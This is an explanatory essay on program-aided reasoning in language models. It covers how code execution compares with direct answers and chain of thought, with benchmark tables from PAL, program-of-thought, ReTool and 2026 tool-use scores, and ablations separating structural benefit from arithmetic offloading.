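# What program-aided reasoning gains reveal about the limits of computation inside language models

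## How a language model reaches an answer with and without code

In program-aided reasoning, a language model writes a short computer program, and an ordinary interpreter such as Python runs it to get the answer. Computers are good at the sums that language models tend to get wrong, and on mathematics questions this method often works better than leaving the model to produce the answer by itself. The difference in accuracy, for the same model and the same questions, is called the tool gap. How much the gap reveals about what a neural network cannot work out internally depends on what the model has to do with and without code.

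### Tokens, layers and passes

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, digits or small groups of digits. Nearly all large models are transformers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this design step by step. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step gives every position a weighted mix of the vectors at its own and earlier positions, and a feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. The network uses the top layer's vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one of the likely ones becomes the next token.

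A forward pass is one run through the model's layers, from the input to a single next token. The designers fix the number of layers (the depth) in advance, so a forward pass uses as many layers for an easy question as for a hard one.

To write more than one token, the model runs again with its own output added to the input. If TF stands for a forward pass followed by the choice of the likeliest token, and x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the question, then

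xₙ₊₁ = TF(x₁, …, xₙ)
xₙ₊₂ = TF(x₁, …, xₙ, xₙ₊₁)

and so on. Whatever the model writes on its way to an answer therefore becomes input to the passes that follow. A number that came out at the top of the stack goes back in at the bottom, and the whole stack is available again to do something with it. Li and colleagues describe the advantage in terms of serial steps, meaning steps that must wait for one another's results. Without written working, the depth limits how many of these the network can do; T written tokens raise the limit to about T.

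There is evidence that a small model uses the intermediate results it writes down, though not always. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B to multiply numbers. When it had to answer directly, it began to struggle with two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones. With written steps it was almost perfect, and removing the ordinary words from those steps, leaving only numbers and symbols, reduced accuracy only slightly. The researchers then altered the steps. In one case, while the model was working out 8493 × 7, they changed a carry from 2 to 4, and the model went on to write 59471 instead of 59451, as the false carry implies. But when one of the numbers being multiplied was as easy as 1, the model sometimes ignored the altered carry and copied the other number.

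### One bakery, three settings

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) introduced program-aided language models. One of its examples asks how many loaves a bakery has left after baking 200, selling 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and taking back 6 unsold loaves from a grocery store. The answer is 74.

There are three ways to put this to a model, and in each the prompt contains a few solved examples for the model to imitate. For a direct answer, the examples consist of a question and a number, so the model goes straight to a number of its own. It would have to produce 74 with nothing written beforehand. (A long answer takes several tokens, hence several passes, but each of those tokens is a piece of the answer and leaves no room for working.)

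In a chain-of-thought prompt, the examples also spell out intermediate steps in ordinary language. Given the bakery question in this form, the model (OpenAI's Codex by default in these experiments) wrote that the bakers sold 93 + 39 = 132 loaves and had 200 − 132 − 6 = 62 left.

In the program setting, the examples contain code, and the model writes code too. Here it named each quantity in the question, such as `loaves_baked` and `loaves_returned`. The last line subtracted the morning and afternoon sales from the loaves baked and added the returned loaves. Python ran the program and printed 74.

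The model answered 62 because it subtracted the returned loaves when it should have added them. Its arithmetic was correct, since 93 + 39 is 132 and 200 − 132 − 6 is 62. The mistake is therefore a reasoning error (a wrong choice of operation, quantity or plan) and not a calculation slip (a wrong result for a correctly chosen operation). A calculator would not have helped, because the same subtraction would still give 62.

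In the program setting, the correct answer of 74 came from the text of the program, which the model wrote unaided. Gao and colleagues ran each program once, after the model had finished writing it, so Python could not have corrected a wrong sign. Had the model put a minus in front of `loaves_returned`, Python would have printed 62. Naming the quantities may have helped the model see whether to add or subtract the returned loaves, or a different prompt may just have changed the outcome of a close call. One example can't settle that, but it is a reason not to assume that a program beats written working because the network cannot add.

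### What is left for the network to do

To answer a word problem correctly, a solver must read the question, choose the operations, carry them out, keep track of intermediate values and report the result. This section uses these five steps because the settings with and without code distribute them differently. *SMART (2025)*, a scheme for testing models, instead separates understanding, planning, arithmetic and checking, based on George Pólya's account of problem solving and a method teachers use to diagnose pupils' mistakes.

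| Step | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Program plus interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the question | Network | Network | Network |
| Choose the operations | Network, with nothing written | Network, in words | Network, in code |
| Carry them out | Network, in the passes that produce the answer | Network, one written step at a time | Interpreter |
| Keep track of values | Network, in its internal vectors | Network, by looking back at what it wrote | Interpreter stores them; network must use the right names |
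| Report the answer | Network | Network, from its own working | Interpreter prints it |

The interpreter doesn't help with the top two rows. If a model misreads a question or picks the wrong operation, Python will run the wrong calculation.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, tested separately how well models choose a calculation and how well they carry it out. In one question, someone earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. A model can be asked for the final number, 10, for just the expression, 12 × (50/60), or for the value of the expression once it is given. Without writing out intermediate steps, models from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families were better at producing expressions than at evaluating them. Allowing written steps raised accuracy at evaluating expressions by 58.7 percentage points on average across four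 models, but at producing them by only 17.6 points when the expressions used numbers and 6.7 points when they used letters instead.

This is good evidence that a model can reason correctly and still give a wrong final number. But the comparison may slightly overstate how well the model does at the choosing step. An expression is several tokens long, and each pass can use the tokens already written, so a model that writes out an expression gets some of the benefit of written working, while a model that must give 10 immediately gets none.

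*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes a related complaint. It separates planning a long task from executing the plan, and argues that researchers have wrongly blamed failures of execution on weak reasoning or planning, perhaps because carrying out a known plan looks too routine to go wrong.

### The inference, and two comparisons under one name

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, a method very close to PAL, argue that language models should express their reasoning as a program and leave the computing to Python. They say that models make arithmetic errors, especially with large numbers, cannot solve complicated expressions such as polynomial equations, and are inefficient at writing out long repetitions. The argument can be reversed to infer that if accuracy rises when an interpreter takes over a step, the network could not do that step reliably.

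That would be fair if the interpreter took over one step and nothing else changed, but usually the model also sees different examples, writes in a different form and has its final answer extracted in a different way.

The term "closed-book" is also ambiguous, because it means without tools and so covers both direct answers and answers with written working (chain of thought). On GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, Chen and colleagues report that Codex scores 19.7% with direct answers, 63.1% with chain of thought and 71.6% with programs. The gain from programs is therefore 51.9 points over direct answers but only 8.5 points over chain of thought. Written working alone closes more than four fifths of the larger gap. On FinQA, where the questions concern companies' financial reports and the numbers can run into millions, the three scores are 25.6%, 40.4% and 64.5%, so written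 working closes well under half of the gap between direct answers and programs.

A model that writes a program instead of answering directly gets both an interpreter and many more forward passes, because writing a program is a way of writing down steps. A performance gap between the two methods might show only that the network needed more passes. Comparing a program with written working is a better test of the interpreter, since the model writes out a solution in both cases, although the form of the solution still differs. Anyone claiming a closed-book failure should specify which comparison the claim rests on. This matters even more for reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, which write long working by default, so "closed-book" rarely means a direct answer for them.

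Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, would resist drawing any conclusion about ability from the direct answer. They compare this kind of test to asking a student to solve a problem mentally when the student would succeed at once with pen and paper. Something other than a lack of competence may explain the failure. They also describe a dispute over letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. Some researchers concluded from models' poor scores that they could not reason by analogy. Others replied that the puzzles required counting positions, which the models did badly without a Python interpreter. On that view, the interpreter removes an obstacle that has little to do with analogy.

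*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) found a similar effect across analogies, reflective reasoning, word prediction and judgments of grammar. More demanding test methods lowered scores, especially for models with fewer parameters and less training data. Writing a valid program is also a demand, so the tool gap can also understate how much an interpreter helps a model that codes badly.

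The pen-and-paper comparison has a limit. A test of what a network can compute in a single forward pass has to take away the paper, so a direct answer is the right thing to measure. But that answer is nearly irrelevant to what the model can do when it has room to work. Both questions are reasonable, and a lot of confusion comes from using evidence about one to answer the other.

### Three readings of a failure

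If a clean comparison shows that the model fails at a step without the tool, the architecture may be unable to do that step, meaning that no choice of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would make a network of that design succeed. No number of failed examples can prove this. It takes a mathematical argument, and the main ones concern how much a network of fixed depth can do without writing out intermediate steps.

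A model may also fail at a calculation because it has not learned to do it, although a network of the same design could. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers and give the answer directly. Ordinary training on questions and answers got it to less than 1% accuracy, and a twelve-layer network did no better. They then trained another network of the two-layer design on examples with written steps, removing a few more steps at each stage until only the question and answer remained. This network reached 100% accuracy while still answering directly. Someone who saw only the earlier failures might well have concluded that transformers cannot multiply four-digit numbers without writing out the steps.

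The way digits are written can also affect accuracy. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer network on the same size of multiplication, again with direct answers. It scored 1% in a single run without spaces between the digits, and 89%, 80% and 78% in three runs with a space token between them. The low score looks like another failure of learning, but the spaces also give the network extra positions to compute in, and the experiment does not separate that from other explanations. This makes the result harder to interpret than Bai and colleagues' result, where the format of the final test stayed the same.

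The remaining possibility is that the model can do the step but does it unreliably. Even when a model can add, a small error rate is enough to ruin a long calculation. Chen and colleagues point out that if each addition has a 90% chance of being right, a chain of 50 additions comes out right less than 1% of the time.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, think this multiplication of independent chances is too simple, and report that it fits real models badly. In their account, slight inaccuracies in attention build up over the length of a task, and the model writes a wrong token once the total error crosses a threshold τ. They represent the largest error by q components, each drawn from a normal distribution whose variance grows with the square of the task's length c. Accuracy is then

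P(E₁² + … + E_q² < τ²), with each Eᵢ ~ N(0, σ²c²).

The curve stays near 100% for short tasks and then falls, which can look like an ability suddenly failing. It was tested with eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all of which wrote out their working. The curve fitted most of the results well, missed systematically in some cases and failed outright in one. A variance that grows in proportion to length fitted about as well, so the evidence supports accumulating noise in general more than this exact version of it.

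Models are also unreliable on short, easy problems. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) checked 300 GSM8K questions, removed 26 that were badly posed and corrected the answer to one more. It did the same for fourteen other benchmarks. On most of the cleaned sets, every leading model as of January 2025 still made at least one error, including on elementary word problems, even though the models could write out their working. Such lapses probably account for much of the small gain from tools when accuracy is already high. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4 solved 92.0% of GSM8K with written working and 97.2% with programs. A few of the extra questions may have required arithmetic it couldn't do without code, but a model that gets 92% right can evidently do most of the arithmetic in grade-school problems.

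## How program-aided prompting works and how much it gains

Gao and colleagues published PAL in November 2022, and Chen and colleagues published program-of-thought prompting the same month. Both groups used existing models, mainly Codex, rather than training new ones. They rewrote the prompt so that the model would write a program, then ran that program.

### From worked examples to a running program

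Gao and colleagues reused worked examples from earlier chain-of-thought prompts where they could, so that the prompts for both methods used the same questions, and rewrote each solution as Python. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The program stores these three numbers under names such as `money_initial` and `bagel_cost`. It multiplies the number of bagels by the price to get `money_spent`, subtracts that from `money_initial`, and stores the difference as `answer`.

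The program-aided example omits the $15 she spends and the $8 she has left, both of which a chain-of-thought example would include. Gao and colleagues left out these results because they wanted the model to write the calculations and Python to compute them.

The new question follows the examples, and the model writes a program for it in the same style, choosing the most likely token at each step. Python runs the program once, and the value of `answer` counts as the model's answer.

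Python would run the program the same way if its variables were named a, b and c. The prompts use descriptive names because they help the language model connect each line to something in the question, and accuracy drops without them. Some prompts also explain the code in ordinary language, using comments that Python ignores. These comments didn't improve accuracy further on math problems, so Gao and colleagues kept only the descriptive names for those problems.

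Chen and colleagues chose four to eight examples for each benchmark by testing candidates on a small validation set. Their programs could also call SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Finding the interest rate in one of their questions requires solving a cubic equation. The model declares `interest_rate` as an unknown, writes the sums of money in terms of it, and passes the resulting equation to SymPy's `solve` function. The model has to state the equation correctly but doesn't need a method for solving it. Similarly, a loop can repeat a step 50 times in a few lines of code.

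On some questions, the model still has to do a bit of the arithmetic after the program has run. In one from AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, two trains meet 2.05 hours after 11 AM and the options are clock times. Chen and colleagues gave the 2.05 back to the model, which had to convert it to a time (1:03 PM) and pick an option.

The researchers also tried a prompt with an instruction and no examples. The model sometimes wrote its reasoning in comments instead of code, leaving nothing for Python to run, so they slightly lowered the probability of the symbol that starts a comment.

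### What Codex gained in 2022

These are the main results for Codex, in percent. The last column is the tool gap measured against chain of thought. The scores are old, but they cover an unusually wide range of questions for a single model.

| Benchmark | Questions | Reported by | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Program | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | Gao and colleagues | 19.7 | 65.6 | 72.0 | 6.4 |
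| SVAMP | Short word problems | Gao and colleagues | 69.9 | 74.8 | 79.4 | 4.6 |
| AddSub | Addition and subtraction problems | Gao and colleagues | 90.9 | 86.0 | 92.5 | 6.5 |
| MultiArith | Word problems with several steps | Gao and colleagues | 44.0 | 95.9 | 99.2 | 3.3 |
| Colored Objects | Objects in a row | Gao and colleagues | 75.7 | 86.3 | 95.1 | 8.8 |
| Penguins | A small table that may change | Gao and colleagues | 71.1 | 79.2 | 93.3 | 14.1 |
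| Date | Working out dates | Gao and colleagues | 49.9 | 64.8 | 76.2 | 11.4 |
| Object Counting | Counting one kind of thing in a list | Gao and colleagues | 37.6 | 73.0 | 96.7 | 23.7 |
| AQuA | Multiple-choice algebra | Chen and colleagues | 29.5 | 45.3 | 54.1 | 8.8 |
| TabMWP | Word problems with a table | Chen and colleagues | 59.4 | 65.2 | 73.2 | 8.0 |
| FinQA | Company financial reports | Chen and colleagues | 25.6 | 40.4 | 64.5 | 24.1 |
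| ConvFinQA | Financial reports, in conversation | Chen and colleagues | 40.0 | 45.6 | 64.6 | 19.0 |
| TATQA | Financial tables and text | Chen and colleagues | 55.0 | 61.4 | 69.0 | 7.6 |

The two widest gaps are on very different material. Chen and colleagues put the FinQA gap down mainly to miscalculation with large numbers. Rounding is unlikely to explain it, because they accepted chain-of-thought answers within 0.1% of the correct one. (Gao and colleagues also built GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with much larger numbers, and the gap there was wider still.)

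Object Counting has no large numbers. A typical question lists items such as a chair, two potatoes, a cauliflower, a lettuce and two tables, and asks how many vegetables there are. In the program setting, the model writes down each vegetable with its quantity, leaves out the furniture, and has Python add up the quantities. The model has to separate vegetables from furniture with or without code, and the addition is easy, yet using programs raised the score by 23.7 points. When the model reasoned in words, its errors probably came more from losing track of the list than from failing at addition.

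The measured gain from programs depends on which closed-book method they are compared with. On AddSub, Codex scored lower with chain of thought than with direct answers, so programs gained 6.5 points over chain of thought but only 1.6 over direct answers.

A gap of a few points on one benchmark is weak evidence that one method is better than another. Gao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both tested the same Codex model with programs on SVAMP, and they got 79.4% and 85.2% respectively. That 5.8-point difference between two versions of the same idea is larger than the 4.6 points that PAL gained over chain of thought. The most likely reason is that the prompts differed, since Chen and colleagues chose theirs to suit each benchmark. They also found that with only two examples in the prompt, accuracy could move by as much as 7 points depending on which two they used. The evidence that programs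 helped Codex at all is much stronger, because they beat chain of thought in every row of the table.

Sampling many answers helps show what kind of failure causes the gap between chain of thought and PAL. In majority voting, the model answers the same question 40 times with some randomness, and the most common answer is used. If the model usually gets a step right and its errors vary, the wrong answers are spread out and the correct one is the most common. On GSM8K, voting raised chain of thought to 78.0% and PAL to 80.4%, which cut the gap from 6.4 points to 2.4. The network could therefore get most of the interpreter's gain on this benchmark through repeated sampling.

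Voting barely narrowed the gap between chain of thought and programs on FinQA, from 24.1 points to 23.7. Chen and colleagues report 44.4% for chain of thought with voting and 68.1% for programs with voting. When Codex reasoned in words, its most frequent answer was evidently wrong on many of these questions. Misreading the financial reports could produce the same wrong answer repeatedly, but Codex had to read the same reports to write its programs. Of the 2022 results, this one comes closest to showing a step that Codex could not do in words, rather than one it did carelessly.

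Chen and colleagues also sorted the AQuA questions by hand into types. Programs helped most with linear and polynomial equations, iteration, symbolic manipulation and combinatorics (counting arrangements or selections). The two methods performed about equally on arithmetic, probability and geometry. AQuA has only 253 test questions, or about 32 per type, so small differences between types could easily be due to chance.

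Still, the arithmetic result doesn't fit well with the idea that programs help because networks are bad at arithmetic. Chen and colleagues conclude that programs are more effective on harder problems. Another possibility is that the problem types with the largest gains are those where Python does more than the arithmetic. SymPy supplies a method for solving an equation, and a loop can go through every case in a counting problem. A model working in words has to choose and carry out each step itself, and can make a mistake at any of them.

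### Coding skill and ceilings

Either of the two scores behind a tool gap can change for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. The clearest example is a GSM8K comparison that Gao and colleagues ran on three successive OpenAI models trained mainly on ordinary text.

| Model | Chain of thought | PAL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 26.5 | 8.6 | −17.9 |
| text-davinci-002 | 46.9 | 65.8 | +18.9 |
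| text-davinci-003 | 65.3 | 69.8 | +4.5 |

Text-davinci-001 did much worse when it wrote programs for an interpreter than when it reasoned in words. It was bad at writing programs, and a faulty program gives a wrong answer or none. Its successor, text-davinci-002, coded well enough to do better with programs than in words. The gap then narrowed with text-davinci-003, which improved by 18.4 points when reasoning in words but only 4.0 with programs. The measured benefit of an interpreter therefore depends heavily on which model is tested.

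Weaker models can still benefit, though. Gao and colleagues tested two older, weaker versions of Codex, which scored lower on GSM8K than the main one, and found that PAL's relative improvement over chain of thought stayed about the same. These models had been trained on code, so they could write programs. But being able to write code isn't enough. Chen and colleagues found that CodeGen, an open 16-billion-parameter model designed for writing code, solved at most 12.7% of GSM8K problems with programs. They suspect that it was too small and had too little training.

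When a model is already highly accurate, the gap shrinks because there is little left to gain. If a model gets 97% right without tools, a perfect tool can add only 3 points. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 97.0% on SVAMP with chain of thought and 97.4% with programs. That difference of four questions in a thousand is too small to read much into.

One way around this is to ask what share of the errors the tool removes:

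share of errors removed = (score with tool − score without) ÷ (100 − score without)

In Chen and colleagues' results on GSM8K, writing programs instead of reasoning in words removed about 23% of Codex's errors and 65% of GPT-4's. The gain in points was smaller for GPT-4, 5.2 against 8.5, because it had missed only 8.0% of the questions in words, while Codex had missed 36.9%. On AQuA, GPT-4 gained more than Codex even in points, 12.0 against 8.8, rising from 72.4% in words to 84.4% with programs. On FinQA, GPT-4 rose from 58.2% to 74.0%, and programs removed about two fifths of its errors, roughly the same share as for Codex.

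The share is unreliable when a model makes very few errors, because a handful of ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys can change it a lot. It is most useful for comparing a weak model with a strong one on the same benchmark, as long as the strong one still gets a fair number of questions wrong.

### Training a model to use the interpreter

Gao and colleagues kept to a single run for simplicity, but they pointed out that the interpreter could instead run the code piece by piece and return each result to the model. Later systems use the back-and-forth version. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, set out the loop formally. Let x be the question. On turn t the model writes some text yₜ and some code cₜ, and the interpreter returns an output oₜ. The next turn is then a sample from

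π(yₜ₊₁, cₜ₊₁ | x, y₀, c₀, o₀, …, yₜ, cₜ, oₜ)

where π stands for the model's probabilities for what to write next. Because the outputs become part of the input, an exact number can influence the model's choice of the next step, and an error message can prompt it to repair the code.

Models can also learn when to call on the interpreter. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to do this in two stages. They started with long solutions in ordinary language and replaced written-out calculations with code and its output wherever code would help. They threw out solutions with wrong final answers and trained the model to imitate the rest.

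The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training makes successful behavior more likely. The model worked with a live interpreter and received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else, with no separate reward for code that ran. Feng and colleagues also excluded the interpreter's outputs from the training objective, so the model was not trained to predict what Python would print.

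For comparison, they trained the same starting model with text alone, including a text-only version of the first stage. They tested the models on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, and averaged their scores over 32 attempts at each year's questions.

| Version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 26.7 | 11.9 |
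| First stage only, with interpreter | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| Both stages, text only | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Both stages, with interpreter (ReTool) | 67.0 | 49.3 |

ReTool scored 27.0 points higher than the text-only model on the 2024 AIME and 12.6 points higher on the 2025 AIME. It needed only 400 steps of reinforcement learning, while the text-only model took 1,080. The AIME has just 30 questions a year, so the difference between the two years could easily be due to which problems happened to suit code. Repeating each question 32 times makes the average steadier but doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having so few questions.

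These large differences measure the benefit of training with an interpreter instead of without one. They aren't strictly tool gaps, because training produced two networks with different weights. Part of the benefit could come from changes in the network itself, if practice with code also changed how the model plans a solution. Testing the trained ReTool model without the interpreter would help separate those changes from the benefit of using the tool, although a model that has come to rely on code might then do worse than it could with other training.

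ReTool used the interpreter for more than calculation. By the end of training, about 98% of responses contained code, and the programs were nearly five times as long as at the start. Feng and colleagues had another model classify the code by purpose, and the main uses were calculation and checking. In one case, ReTool's code called a function that wasn't defined in scope, and ReTool wrote a corrected version after getting an error message. The average response also shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, which Feng and colleagues attribute partly to code replacing long calculations. Because training limited responses to about 16,000 tokens, a model that works everything out in words may sometimes reach the limit before it finishes. ReTool's lead therefore reflects a combination of exact calculation, checking, code repair and shorter responses, and the experiment doesn't show how much each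 contributed.

A model's habits in using the interpreter also matter. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues found that stronger models more often checked intermediate results, abandoned failed attempts and worked backward from the goal. When they added examples of these behaviors to ReTool's training method, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved by 6.3% after the first stage and 10.7% after reinforcement learning. Two of the three models improved at both stages, but Qwen3-8B did worse than with the standard training. Python was the same throughout, so a with-tool score reflects skill at using the tool, as it did for text-davinci-001.

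Feng and colleagues list results that come closer to isolating the tool's effect, with scores for Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct with and without tool use. For this model, the interpreter no longer helped on the grade-school problems in GSM8K, where the score was 95.9% without tools and 95.8% with them. It still helped on harder competition problems, raising the score from 85.9% to 88.1% on MATH500 and from 30.0% to 40.0% on AIME 2024.

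### Scores from 2026

Models now score so high on many math tests that a tool can add almost nothing. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 99.8% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. A tool could raise that score by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Laboratories therefore often report pairs of scores on harder tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions from many fields. R&D World (2026) collected these scores from the laboratories' own documents:

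| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gap | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 | 13% |

The gap between scores with and without tools shrinks as the models get better, but no model here is near 100%, and the share of errors that tools remove varies much less than the gap in points. Between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the gap narrowed because the score without tools improved, while the score with tools hardly changed.

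A with-tools score alone would have hidden that improvement. Even with both scores, the gap is hard to interpret because the tools did more than run code. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, the model could also search the web and open web pages. It could use up to 3 million tokens in total, with the software condensing its earlier work every 50,000 tokens. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had another model check the transcripts for answers copied from such sources, and counted confirmed cases as wrong.

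Those precautions deal with cheating, but a model may still look up a fact that a question depends on. Finding a rare chemical property on the web, for example, can raise its score by supplying missing knowledge rather than by helping it calculate. The 7.9-point gap for Mythos Preview could come largely from search, from code or from the extra tokens. To show what the interpreter contributes, Anthropic would have to publish a score with code execution but no search, at the same token budget. The gap for GPT-5.5 is even harder to compare because OpenAI ran its tests with its own set-up.

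Tests involving images and documents have some of the widest gaps between scores with and without tools. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* lists results from Anthropic's report on its newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. On Chartography, Fable 5.2 scores 73% without tools and 92% with them, while Claude Opus 5.5 scores 64% and 89%. On BenchCAD 2.1, a test of computer-aided design, Fable 5.2 scores 75% without tools and 83% with them, while the best earlier Claude scores were 49% and 65%. The gap narrowed on both tests because scores without tools rose more than scores with them.

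Such gains can come mainly from the harness, the software that supplies a model with its files and tools, rather than from Python. On GDP.pdf, a set of 100 requests about real documents, thezvi's earlier post gives Claude Fable 5 a strict pass rate of 29.8%. The rate rose to 72.7% with an internal harness and to 87.6% with Python tools. Most of the improvement came from the harness, and the rest didn't necessarily come from calculation, since code can also extract the text of a PDF or enlarge part of a page.

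## Is it the program or the interpreter that helps?

With a program-aided prompt, the model writes its solution as code instead of sentences, and Python does the calculations. The structural benefit is the part of the gain that comes from laying out the solution as code, and arithmetic offloading is the part that comes from Python's exact arithmetic. Only arithmetic offloading points to something the network can't compute reliably, because a model could get the structural benefit without any tool by writing its solutions in a better form.

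Researchers have tried to separate the two by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Let A(form, executor) stand for accuracy with a given form of solution and a given way of carrying it out. One approach starts from chain of thought and adds a calculator:

arithmetic offloading = A(words, calculator) − A(words, model)
structural benefit = A(program, Python) − A(words, calculator)

The alternative is to have the model write a program and predict its output, and only then bring in Python:

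structural benefit = A(program, model) − A(words, model)
arithmetic offloading = A(program, Python) − A(program, model)

With either approach, the two parts add up to the tool gap over chain of thought. If the two causes were independent, both approaches would also divide the gap in the same way, but for Codex on GSM8K the two divisions are very different.

### Adding a calculator to written working

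In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used Python as a calculator to correct the model's arithmetic. After the model finished its solution, they ran each equation through Python. When a corrected result appeared again in a later equation, they used text matching to replace it there too. They did not feed the corrections back to the model.

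Chen and colleagues set the results for Codex beside their own results with programs:

| Benchmark | Chain of thought | With calculator | Program | Share of the gain from the calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 63.1 | 65.4 | 71.6 | 2.3 of 8.5 points |
| SVAMP | 76.4 | 77.0 | 85.2 | 0.6 of 8.8 |
| TabMWP | 65.2 | 65.8 | 73.2 | 0.6 of 8.0 |
| AQuA | 45.3 | 45.3 | 54.1 | 0 of 8.8 |

The calculator accounts for about a quarter of the gain on GSM8K and almost none of it elsewhere, but its 2.3 points are a lower bound on what exact arithmetic could have added. Chen and colleagues attribute the calculator's weak results mainly to "its rigid post-processing step", which missed many of the results that needed correcting. The calculator can only fix an equation that the software recognizes, and people and models often calculate in words.

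Wei and colleagues tested five models on AQuA, and adding a calculator changed none of their scores. This result probably doesn't measure arithmetic. AQuA questions are multiple-choice, so a solution ends with a letter, which the model has already written by the time the calculator runs. Correcting the arithmetic above the letter doesn't change it.

On ASDiv, another set of short word problems, the calculator even lowered accuracy, from 80.4% to 80.0% for Codex and from 73.9% to 72.6% for PaLM, a Google model. Correct arithmetic can't make a correct equation give a wrong answer, so the text matching may have replaced numbers it should have left alone. Some equations may also have been wrong, and the model's arithmetic errors happened to produce the right answer.

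The 6.2 points left over for structure on GSM8K are also uncertain. Gao and colleagues got 65.6% from Codex with chain of thought and no calculator, slightly more than Wei and colleagues got with one. This kind of variation doesn't affect the calculator's 2.3 points, which come from correcting a single set of solutions. But the remainder comes from comparing results with different prompts, so it could easily be off by a couple of points.

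A calculator can help much more when the model sees its results. In *CALC-X and CALCFORMERS*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) trained small models to mark each calculation with a tag as they wrote. When the model closed the tag, a calculator inserted the result into the text, and the model continued from there. For comparison, they trained the same starting models on the original versions of the problems, without the calculator. With the calculator, T5-XL (3 billion parameters) scored 39.6% on GSM8K and 44.7% on SVAMP, compared with 19.2% and 24.7% without it.

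But T5-XL scored 33.5% on AQuA either way. Kadlčík and colleagues trace this to the training examples. The human-written solutions in AQuA often express a calculation in words, such as "ten pages per day means seventy pages per week", but the software that added the tags looked for equals signs. It found only 1.6 calculations per solution on average, so the models learned to use the calculator inconsistently on this kind of question.

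Codex might not have gained the twenty points that T5-XL did, because T5-XL is a far weaker model and presumably makes many more slips. With a cruder calculator, Wei and colleagues raised the SVAMP score of UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, from 12.5% to 28.3%, but raised Codex's by only 0.6 points. We don't know how much Codex would have gained from a properly connected calculator, but it would probably have been more than 2.3 points.

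### Changing the program and keeping Python

If Python runs every version of a program, any difference in accuracy between the versions has to come from how the model wrote them. Gao and colleagues used this fact to test whether descriptive names matter. In the example about Olivia's bagels, they replaced `money_initial`, `bagels` and `bagel_cost` with `a`, `b` and `c`, so the program became lines such as `d = b * c` and `e = a - d`. In a third version, they kept the single letters but added comments such as "number of bagels bought".

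On math problems, Codex scored 71.8% using programs with descriptive variable names, 59.0% with single-letter names, and 69.0% with single-letter names and comments. Chain of thought scored 63.1%. Python did all the arithmetic in the programs, so arithmetic can't explain any of the 12.8-point gap between the best and worst of them. With single-letter names, programs did worse than chain of thought, even though their arithmetic was exact and chain of thought worked everything out in words.

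This is probably because the model uses its own program as notes. When it writes a later line, it has to pick the right quantities from the earlier ones, which is easier if a variable is named `bagel_cost` rather than `c`. Comments restore most of the benefit, which suggests that the ordinary language in a program matters as much as its formal structure.

Removing the steps hurts more than removing the names. Gao and colleagues had Codex write its whole solution as one expression. For a boy who has five toys and gets two from each parent, the program was just `return 5 + 2 + 2`. The score on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 47.8%. Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on three benchmarks:

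| What the model writes | GSM8K | SVAMP | FinQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with steps and descriptive names | 71.6 | 85.2 | 64.5 |
| Program with steps, names replaced by a, b, c | 60.2 | 83.8 | 61.6 |
| A single equation | 45.8 | 81.9 | 58.9 |
| Chain of thought, without Python | 63.1 | 76.4 | 40.4 |

A single equation removes both the names and the steps, so the third row combines two changes. On GSM8K, losing the names accounts for 11.4 points of the drop and losing the steps for another 14.4. An equation run in Python scores 17.3 points below chain of thought without Python, so on these questions writing out the steps helps more than having Python do the arithmetic.

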